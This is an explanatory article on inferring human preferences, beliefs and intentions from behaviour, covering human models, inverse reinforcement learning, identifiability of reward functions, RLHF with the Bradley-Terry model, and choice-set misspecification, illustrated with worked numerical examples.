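# Inferring human beliefs, intentions and preferences from behaviour, and the risks of a fixed model of the human

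## Why every inference about a person needs a model of the person

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. The evidence may be an action, a purchase, a star rating, a correction or a sentence. Economists have worked on the problem since at least the 1930s, and psychologists study how people infer one another's preferences in daily life. AI researchers took it up because a system needs some account of what would help a person, and people can rarely write that account down. For example, nobody knows which numerical score would teach a robot to scramble an egg. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) use this example from earlier work to explain why researchers try to learn such scores from behaviour.

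An observer can infer little about a person from behaviour alone. Suppose someone walks from home to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes the walker knew the opening hours has to find another reason for the trip, and may conclude that the walker likes walks. A system that allows for ignorance can infer that the walker wanted a drink. The example comes from an essay on the AI Alignment Forum by the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans, who argue that actions depend on both preferences and beliefs, and that an observer never sees either directly. To infer what the walker wanted, the observer has to assume something about how preferences and beliefs lead to behaviour. That assumption is the human model, sometimes called a behavioural model.

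### Wants, beliefs and the rule that joins them

A preference is a ranking of outcomes, such as having coffee over going without. A belief is something the person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly, such as that the café stays open until six. An intention is a goal together with the plan the person is following to reach it, such as getting coffee by walking down the high street. If roadworks block the high street, the intention changes but the preference does not. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute such states to other people and use them to predict behaviour. According to the review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, people have no direct access to other minds and can only infer what is in them.

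The same action can have different kinds of explanation. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug widely known to be useless. The person may falsely believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. A pharmacist trying to help would respond differently in each case.

Most formal work describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (where the walker is, whether the café is open), a set of actions (walk on, turn back), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function, which attaches a number to each action in each state. Those numbers stand for what the person wants. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: at 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine-tenths of the same reward now. A policy π gives the probability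 of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward it earns on average from a starting state s₀:

V(π, s₀) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An optimal policy has the highest value from every state, and the regret of any other policy is the difference between the optimal policy's value and its own.

Beliefs enter the model as probabilities. Suppose the walk reduces reward by 1 unit, the drink adds r units, and the walker thinks the café is open with probability p. Someone who chooses optimally sets out whenever p × r is greater than 1. A walker who values the drink at 2 and is 90% sure the café is open expects 1.8 units from the drink, and so does one who values it at 9 but gives the café only a 20% chance of being open. Both set out, so an observer who sees only the walk can't tell that the second walker values the drink more than four times as much.

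A human model can be written as a function that takes a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and returns a policy, which describes how they would act given those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this function a planner and include in it all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. The policy a method assumes may differ from the person's true policy, and this mismatch is called misspecification. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, therefore use separate symbols for the two policies.

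Researchers mostly use very simple human models. The simplest assumes that the person always chooses the best action. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(value/σ), where σ sets the amount of noise, so better options are more likely but mistakes happen. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that the standard models all in effect assume that people are optimal apart from some noise, and expect them to be misspecified in most situations. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, give practical reasons for still assuming near-optimality. The assumption is false in fundamental ways, but it supports algorithms that scale up and predictions that generalise, and until recently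 there was no comparably general theory of how people fall short of it.

### One order, three conclusions

A diner chooses between two dishes, A and B, and orders A. Before the order, the observer thought it equally likely that the diner preferred either dish. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the diner prefers A, now that the order is in:

P(prefers A | orders A) = P(orders A | prefers A) × 0.5 / [ P(orders A | prefers A) × 0.5 + P(orders A | prefers B) × 0.5 ]

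The observer knows the order and starts with a 50/50 guess about the preference, but the chances of ordering A given each preference have to come from a model of the diner. If diners get the dish they prefer 90% of the time, the probability that this diner wanted A is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. If they often misread the menu and succeed only 60% of the time, it is 0.6. If a printing error has swapped the labels for most diners, so that they succeed only 20% of the time, it is 0.2, and the order for A is evidence that the diner wanted B.

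Observing more orders does not correct a wrong model. The table also shows the result of seeing the same diner order A five times, assuming that slips are independent across visits.

| Human model | Chance of ordering the preferred dish | Probability of preferring A after one order of A | After five orders of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable diners | 90% | 0.9 | 0.99998 |
| Diners who often misread | 60% | 0.6 | 0.88 |
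| Labels swapped for most | 20% | 0.2 | 0.001 |

Each order multiplies the odds that the diner prefers A by a constant factor, which is set by the observer's model of diners: 9 if they are reliable, 1.5 if they often misread, and 1/4 if the labels are swapped. Further orders gradually outweigh a bad starting guess, but if the model is bad, they only make the observer surer of whatever it implied at the first order.

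Boltzmann rationality can account for some of these cases. Measured in units of σ, a value gap of about 2.2 between the dishes makes a Boltzmann-rational diner choose the better one 90% of the time, and a gap of about 0.4 makes the rate 60%. No gap can make the rate 20%, because the model gives the better of two options at least an even chance, however much noise it allows. Adding noise can therefore weaken a conclusion but never reverse it. To handle the swapped labels, the observer needs a model in which the diner falsely believes that the line marked A is dish B.

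Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is a sum over possible planners, each weighted by its probability. Without those weights, the likelihood is undefined. An observer in the restaurant who assumes nothing about how diners choose therefore has no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule.

The observer could try to learn the human model too, but that also takes assumptions about people. Watching whether the diner sends the plate back would help, and checking the menu for misprints would help more. But sending a plate back is also behaviour, and reading it as disappointment takes an assumption about when people complain. Even before that, the observer needs assumptions to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Whether the blow is evidence of his values depends on the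 mental process behind it, which a video doesn't record. A system that uses ready-made software to label the actions in the video relies on that software's criteria for what counts as an action, without checking them.

### Two ways for a model to be fixed

A fixed human model is one that the system never revises. The word "fixed" covers two assumptions, and a method can make either without the other.

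A system with a fixed model of the human applies one rule for how people choose to everybody, typically Boltzmann rationality with a single noise level, and does not check whether a particular person follows it. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of driving on ice. Someone with long experience of driving in North Dakota may have learned to watch for ice, while someone who drives mostly in southern California may have learned to ignore it. In their simulated road, where ice makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4, the optimal driver avoids both patches of ice, while a driver with a strong bias to ignore ice drives over both and risks hitting parked cars. If an observer's model assumes that every driver notices everything, it can explain the second driver's route only by adjusting the reward, so the driver appears not to mind a crash much.

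The other assumption is that the person's wants never change, so the system treats all behaviour, early and late, as evidence about the same wants. If a diner orders A on twenty visits and B on the next twenty, the best explanation under this assumption is that the diner is nearly indifferent or that the choices are very noisy. A system that allows wants to change can instead infer that the diner's taste changed halfway through, and that tomorrow's order will probably be B.

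Skalse and Abate note that researchers typically assume a stationary policy, meaning that the way a person chooses actions does not change with time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the same observation about several studies that go beyond treating human error as simple noise, either by modelling a person's uncertainty or by learning their particular suboptimality from data. Assuming a stationary policy is stronger than assuming constant preferences, because it also excludes people whose preferences stay the same while they learn how to satisfy them.

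### Why not just copy the person?

Copying people's behaviour without inferring what they want avoids much of this trouble. Imitation learning fits a policy directly to records of what people did in each situation, without assuming that they acted well. Banerjee and colleagues grant that it works well where data are plentiful and new situations resemble the old ones, as in highway driving.

However, a system that only copies a person can't be expected to do better than that person. A perfect copy of the diner with the misprinted menu orders the wrong dish four times in five. A system that correctly inferred what the diner wanted could do better, and outperforming people is one of the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann list for learning a reward function. Rawat and Rust describe a large commercial case in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips,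 including how people trade distance against traffic, hills and scenery, and used the result to recommend routes. Route quality improved by 16–24%.

The other reason to model the person is to handle new situations. Hong and colleagues say that researchers infer rewards rather than clone the policy because they do not know in advance where the system will have to act. A policy lists responses to circumstances the person has met, whereas a reward function can be optimised again when circumstances change. In one experiment that Rawat and Rust report, a simulated four-legged robot trained by an imitation method failed completely once the researchers disabled two of its legs, while a robot with a learned reward function developed a new crawling gait. Economists use estimated preferences in the same way. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past behaviour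 alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), in work that Rawat and Rust summarise, estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and then computed how they would act under untried taxes.

Inferring what a person wants, rather than copying what they do, helps only if the inferred reward is right. A system that copies a person's mistake will repeat it mostly in similar situations, whereas a system with the wrong reward function will pursue it with full competence in new situations too. An inferred reward function is useful because it applies beyond the observed behaviour, but this also makes errors in the model of the person more worrying.

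### Where the idea came from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Economists call the approach that grew out of this revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was highly influential, but economists have largely not gone as far as Samuelson proposed. One difficulty, as in the café example, is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if the observer could take the beliefs as given.

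Economists built statistical models of choice anyway. Daniel McFadden's 1973 work treated single choices as partly random, and John Rust extended the method in 1987 to decisions that unfold over time. Computer scientists came to the problem separately. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed it for machine learning, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. The method is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to good behaviour. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in its introduction to the field.

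Cognitive scientists have studied how people interpret one another's behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that an observer has a model of how a roughly rational agent pursues its goals, and works backwards from an action to the goal that would have produced it. They developed this idea, which they called inverse planning, in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reports that such models can closely match human observers' judgements. This is good evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but weaker evidence that their interpretations are correct, because the observer and the model may share a mistaken assumption.

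Rawat and Rust show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula, in which choice probabilities are proportional to the exponential of value. The two groups interpret it differently. In the economists' version, the person always takes the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything that affected it. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the formula as a description of someone who plans imperfectly. For example, a diner might order A nine times in ten and B once. On the economists' reading, the order for B reflects a passing craving, and a waiter who brought A instead would be making a mistake. If the diner plans imperfectly, ordering B was the mistake, and the diner would be better off if the waiter brought A.

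## Inferring a reward function from a person's actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a Markov decision process that describes the person's situation but has no reward function. The probabilities of moving between its states are called the dynamics. IRL also takes a record of the person's behaviour, called the demonstrations, which lists the states they were in and the action they took in each. Given a human model, the algorithm looks for a reward function that would account for the demonstrations.

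Designers usually narrow the search by choosing some features of each state, such as metres of riverside path or the number of road crossings, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the weights are then unknown. Depending on the method, the output is one set of weights, a policy that earns a high reward under those weights, or a probability distribution over rewards.

### Three models of the demonstrator

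The human models in common use rely on a quantity called Q. Q\*(s, a) is the discounted reward a person can expect if they take action a in state s and choose optimally from then on. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat three models as standard. Under optimality, the person takes only actions with the highest Q\*. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of each action is

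P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Here β is 1/σ, the inverse of the noise level in the previous section, so a high β means few mistakes.

The remaining model, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the person's choice in a state. It is zero if they always do the same thing and highest if they choose at random. The weight α sets the size of the bonus. The resulting action probabilities again have an exponential form, proportional to exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α), but with a different Q:

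Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s′, a′)/α) ]

A Boltzmann-rational person rates each action as if they would make no mistakes afterwards, although they will. Under maximum causal entropy, the person takes the randomness of their later actions into account, and a state is worth more if it offers several good options. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a direct train and a journey that is slightly faster unless the traveller misses a connection. A traveller who knows they make mistakes may sensibly take the direct train.

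The choice of model matters even in a tiny example. Suppose a walker can reach the café by a direct street or a scenic path, and takes the scenic path on 73% of days. An optimal walker with the slightest preference would take the same route every day, so under optimality the two routes must be worth exactly the same. Under Boltzmann rationality, dividing one choice probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

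β × [ Q\*(scenic) − Q\*(direct) ] = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

The scenic route is worth 1 unit more if β is 1, but only 0.5 units more if β is 2. An erratic walker who loves the scenery and a steadier one who mildly likes it produce the same record, so the observer can recover the product of β and the reward but not either one separately.

### Doing as well as the expert

Some early methods tried to match an expert's performance rather than recover the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a system that could learn to drive by watching a driver, without a hand-written reward function. Their max-margin method uses a policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations.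 A policy with the same feature expectations as the expert's therefore has the same value, whatever the true weights are.

The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, within a fixed overall size, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

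When the algorithm stops, for any weights of the allowed size, including the true ones, at least one policy in the collection scores no more than ε below the expert. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only a little faster than the number of features. They did not have to assume that the expert was optimal, but they stated that the method does not necessarily find the expert's reward function. That is acceptable for a system that only has to drive as well as the expert, but less so for one that has to infer what a person wants.

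### Guess, predict, compare, adjust

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that matching features leaves too much open. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and many different mixtures of policies can collect the same features. They proposed choosing the probability distribution over paths that matches the observed features and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. If actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

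P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

where f is the path's feature totals, θ is the weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and higher reward makes a path exponentially more likely.

Fitting θ then means finding the weights that make the observed paths most probable, which is ordinary maximum likelihood. The slope of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the counts that the current weights predict. The algorithm guesses the weights, solves for the policy they imply, and works out how often that policy would visit each state, which gives the predicted counts. It then raises the weights on features the person collected more of than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats. If each action has only one possible outcome, the log-likelihood has no local maximum below the global one where the algorithm could get stuck.

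For the walker, give the scenic path one unit of "scenery" and the street none, and let each adjustment be four times the gap:

| Round | Weight on scenery | Predicted scenic walks | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.0 points |
| 2 | 0.92 | 71.5% | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 0.98 | 72.7% | 0.3 points |
| 4 | 0.99 | 72.9% | 0.1 points |

The weight settles at about 1, the log-odds from before, because the formula fixes the noise level at 1.

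Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. They described the road network's more than 300,000 segments by 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. They then tested the model on trips it had not trained on, giving it only the start and destination. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 72.4% for a rule that predicted the fastest route, 75.3% for a max-margin method, and 77.3% for a model that applied the Boltzmann formula at each junction. The learned weights therefore carry information about drivers, although much of what they predict follows from drivers wanting to arrive quickly. The test also used the same city as the training data, and it can't show whether the weights are the drivers' actual reasons.

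Ziebart and colleagues use an example with three equally good routes from A to B to show how their maximum-entropy model differs from the junction-by-junction model. At the first fork, one branch is route 3, and the other later splits into routes 1 and 2. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann formula, applied at each junction, gives the two branches at the first fork equal probability because they are equally good, so route 3 gets a half and the others a quarter each. If travellers split evenly over the three routes, an observer using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would conclude that route 3 is worth about 0.7 units less than the others, while one using the maximum-entropy model would conclude that all three are worth the same.

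### Keeping several explanations alive

Both methods above return a single answer, even when the evidence is thin. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead compute how probable each reward function is, given the demonstrations:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

P(R) is the prior, the probability of the reward function before any observation. The other factors come from the Boltzmann formula. The prior can express general knowledge about the task. For example, if most states probably don't matter, the designer can use a prior that favours rewards near zero. If the person is probably heading for a goal, a prior that favours a few high rewards and many low ones is better.

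Suppose the observer thinks the scenic route is equally likely to be worth 0, 1 or 2 units more than the street, and knows that β is 1. After 11 walks, 8 of them scenic, the probabilities of these values are about 18%, 59% and 23%. After 110 walks with the same proportion, the probability of the middle value is over 99.9%. A maximum-likelihood fit would give almost exactly 1 in both cases, without showing that the first estimate is much less certain.

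To act on such a distribution, a system can average the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and follow the best policy for the average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this minimises the expected loss. Computing the distribution is harder, because each candidate reward poses a new planning problem. Their sampling algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves through the candidates in small steps and updates the current policy only when a step makes it suboptimal. Researchers are still working on better samplers. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests one of these, ValueWalk, against PolicyWalk.

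Keeping a distribution over reward functions does not resolve every ambiguity. If two reward functions imply the same action probabilities, every demonstration is equally likely under both, so their relative odds stay at their prior value however many demonstrations the observer sees.

### What stays open under a correct model

Identifiability concerns which reward functions remain possible when the observer has unlimited data and the right model of the human. Skalse and Abate characterise this set exactly for the standard models. If the person is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, and the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise level, behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change that leave the behaviour the same. If the observer doesn't know the noise level, a third kind of change is also possible.

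That addition is positive scaling. As with the walker, doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour the same. Scaling never changes which of two policies is better for this person, even in a new environment. It would matter to a system that has to weigh one person's wants against another's, because the size of the numbers would then affect whose wants the system favours.

The next change is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

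R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the amount Φ adds on entering a state cancels the amount it subtracts on leaving, after discounting. The total discounted reward therefore changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Q\* also falls by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Suppose the scenic path runs through a park, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the park and 0 elsewhere. The new reward function adds 9 for entering the park and subtracts 10 for leaving it one step later. Discounted back to the start at home, the total change is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

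The other change is to redistribute reward over next states. When an action can lead to several outcomes, behaviour depends only on the average reward over them, so any reward function that keeps this average the same for every state and action fits the behaviour equally well.

All of these changes are harmless in the original environment because they don't alter the ranking of possible policies. Under the optimality model, behaviour reveals less. It shows which policies are best but usually not how the rest compare, so the observer may not know what to recommend if the best option becomes unavailable. A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is.

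The inferred reward causes problems when the system uses it somewhere else. Suppose designers want the system to be more patient than the walker and set γ to 0.99. The park's bonus and penalty no longer cancel: 9 − 0.99 × 10 = −0.9, so the system undervalues the scenic route by 0.9 units. With Φ at 1,000 instead of 10, the error would be 90 units, and no amount of watching the walker would have revealed it.

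Changed dynamics can do as much damage. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid where a step to the right is equally likely to land straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Steps in the other directions slip in the same way. The following numbers fit their example. The first reward function gives 3 for landing straight to the right, −3 for straight to the left and 0 otherwise. The second gives −3 for straight to the right, 3 for either diagonal on the right, 3 for straight to the left, −3 for either diagonal on the left and 0 otherwise. On the slippery grid, both give an average of 1 for a step to the right, −1 for a step to the left and 0 for a step up or down, so they produce identical behaviour. Once the grid is dry and steps land where the person intends, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

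Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics change in even one state, however slightly, some rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. The same holds for any change of discount factor, provided the person's actions affect what happens next.

These are worst-case results, and a reward function that rewards people for slipping diagonally is odd. Skalse and Abate note that a method which favours simple or sparse rewards may do better if the true reward is probably simple or sparse. But the method is then choosing between reward functions on the basis of simplicity rather than the person's behaviour.

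### Narrowing the ambiguity

Economists have long dealt with the problem by convention, such as by setting the reward of one option, like staying at home, to zero. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this kind of rule and study how to use a reward from one environment, such as a test track, in another, such as city streets. If the reward is estimated first and then used for planning, errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. They instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of one source of error, and experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. Their method makes better use of limited data once somebody has chosen a convention, but it can't show that the convention was right. Two conventions that fit driving on the test track equally well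 may imply different driving in the city.

Another approach keeps every reward function that is compatible with the evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several imperfect people who share the same true reward. The method requires an upper limit on how much value each person loses by acting imperfectly. It then keeps only the reward functions under which no one's loss exceeds their limit.

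Suppose the walker loses at most 0.1 units per trip on average. If the scenic route is better, the walker loses out on the 27% of days spent on the street, so the scenic route can be better by at most 0.37 units. If the street is better, the walker loses out on the other 73% of days, so the street can be better by at most 0.14 units. Now add a second walker with the same tastes, who takes the scenic route 90% of the time and loses at most 0.05 units per trip on average. The scenic route can still be up to 0.37 units better, but the street can now be at most 0.06 units better.

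Kim and colleagues prove that the set never grows as people are added. They also prove that it can close in on the rewards that explain optimal behaviour even if nobody in the data is close to optimal, provided that people's behaviour varies enough. They construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method stays wrong by a constant amount, while their method's error can become arbitrarily small. Their method uses no formula for how people make mistakes, but its loss limits serve a similar purpose, and a limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward. The set also always contains a reward that is the same everywhere, which explains nothing, so a system still needs a rule for choosing from the set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose taking a central member, and Kim and colleagues adopt a related idea.

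Watching the person in a different environment can help resolve these ambiguities, but watching longer in the same one doesn't. Many algorithms learn a reward that depends only on the state and the action. Potential shaping then involves an average over next states under the original environment's dynamics, so a shaped reward that leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true reward in that environment generally won't in another. Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. This is useful when the environment is easy to change but the expert's time is limited. A robotics lab, for example, can easily alter the friction of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every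 demonstration.

Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then estimates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would depend on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and picks the environment where that dependence is strongest. Villin and colleagues prove that the error across the available environments then shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In an environment outside the set, some error can remain however many demonstrations are added, because it depends on parts of the reward that can't be inferred from behaviour in any of the available environments.

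In a test with 100 random mazes, the algorithm needed 20 demonstrations when it chose mazes actively from the start to do as well as with 100 spread evenly. The version covered by the proof, which includes the initial cycle, took about 60 to catch up. The algorithm often picked mazes that had no solution. With every goal walled off, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach.

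Another of their experiments measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations from a varied set of small random ones. The loss was 0.13 with active selection and 0.20 when sampling evenly. With a single environment, it was 0.24 for IRL and 0.20 for copying the expert's behaviour. The reward function learned from one environment therefore carried over to new ones worse than the copied policy did, although rewards are supposed to carry over better.

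All of these environments were small, with at most 49 states, and the simulated experts followed the assumed human model exactly, at a noise level the learner knew. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to experts who depart from the model, but it then allows an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

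## Inferring preferences from comparisons, ratings, corrections and edits

A person who can't demonstrate a task can often judge an attempt at it. Many people who couldn't write a good summary of a court ruling could read two summaries and say which is more useful. Developers of language models collect such judgements in bulk and use them to fit a reward function. Fitting the reward function also requires a human model, usually Boltzmann rationality applied to two options.

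### From comparisons to a reward model

A rater sees two outputs, A and B, for the same prompt and picks one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952,

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β(r(A) − r(B)))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), r is the reward and β again sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 1 and A is worth 1 unit more, A has a 73% chance, like the walker's scenic path. The formula takes for granted that the rater saw everything relevant, which is often not so.

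A reward model is a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Developers fit it by minimising the average over all comparisons of

−log sigmoid(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

With β at 1, the loss is 0.31 if the chosen output scores 1 unit higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 unit lower. If raters choose A over B in 73% of many comparisons, the average loss is lowest when A scores 1 unit higher than B. Predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every output for a prompt changes none of them. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether A and B are both good or both bad.

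Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

r(prompt, output) − λ × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the language model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Without the penalty, the model might raise its score while getting worse at things the reward model doesn't capture, such as grammar. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

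Suppose the reference model writes A 10% of the time and B 90%, and the reward for A is 1 higher than for B. If λ, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model, is 0.5, the trained model writes A 45% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it writes A more than 99.9% of the time, although raters chose B 27% of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models RLHF as this kind of exponential tilt. The tilt improves welfare when the objective is stable and the learned reward is correct, but it commits the model to one fixed weighting of what people want and can amplify errors in the learned reward.

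Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, adjusts the language model directly to fit the comparisons, without training a separate reward model. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Corrections, commands and the off switch

In a comparison, the system knows the options because it supplied them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose reading many other kinds of behaviour as choices too, from options that nobody listed. Their model needs a choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done, and a grounding ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The translation is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour and can't score a sentence or a button press. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability that the person chooses option c:

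P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in C.

| What the person does | Assumed options | Translation into robot behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on show | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every possible trajectory | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
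| Switches the robot off | Switch off or do nothing | Stay put from now on, or carry on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction that fits the situation | Any trajectory that obeys the instruction, all equally likely |
| Praises or punishes | Praise or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

If the robot's plan has a reward of −3, doing nothing has a reward of 0 and β is 1, the person presses the off switch with 95% probability. The robot can therefore infer from being switched off that its plan was probably worse than doing nothing, and avoid similar plans later.

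A robot can also interpret instructions better by considering what else the person could have said. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The state of a room can also be evidence of what people want. If a carpet on the shortest route is pristine, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot should too.

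If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, a system can multiply their probabilities, so a demonstration, a push and a shutdown all refine the same estimate of the reward. The same formula can help the system decide which kind of feedback to ask for. Jeon and colleagues point out that people choose the type of feedback they give. If someone reaches for the off switch instead of giving a gentle push, that suggests a small correction would not have fixed the plan.

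The formalism makes these signals comparable, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. It also needs a designer to fill in the middle column of the table. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may get an implicit choice set wrong, because nobody observes it.

### When the system is wrong about the options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, fuller bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

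Freedman and colleagues classify a robot's errors about which options a person had. They combine the person's real options with the ones the robot assumes, then find the best option in the combined set. Each class has a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person could have chosen that best option and B if they couldn't. The number is 1 if the robot's set only omits real options, 2 if it only adds extra ones, and 3 if the two sets partly overlap. There is no class B1, because when the robot only omits options, the person could have chosen anything in the combined set. The classification leaves out cases where the person does something the robot thought impossible, since the robot could then detect its mistake and fall back on a safe policy.

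They tested the classes in four simulated 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. The reward depended on the lava crossed, the time taken and whether the robot reached the goal. In each of 24 trials per class, they drew the two choice sets at random, and a simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own set. The robot inferred the reward once with the person's set and once with the wrong one. Regret here is the true reward lost by using the wrong set, so it is negative if the mistake helped.

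| Class | Robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was 0 in every class, so most errors did no damage. Swapping the two sets turns A1 into A2 and reverses the sign of the regret. B3 has a high mean because of a few errors with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for about half of the class's mean.

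In B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes, and the robot then infers the opposite of the person's preference. Suppose a walker who dislikes mud can take a path with 9 metres of it or one with 10, and takes the first. Assume β is 1 and each metre of mud is worth either −1 or +1 to the walker. If the robot knows the two options, the odds are 2.7 to 1 that the walker dislikes mud. If it thinks the options were 0, 5 and 9 metres, perhaps because it doesn't know that two paths are closed, the walker seems to have picked the muddiest path, and the odds become about 8,000 to 1 that they like mud.

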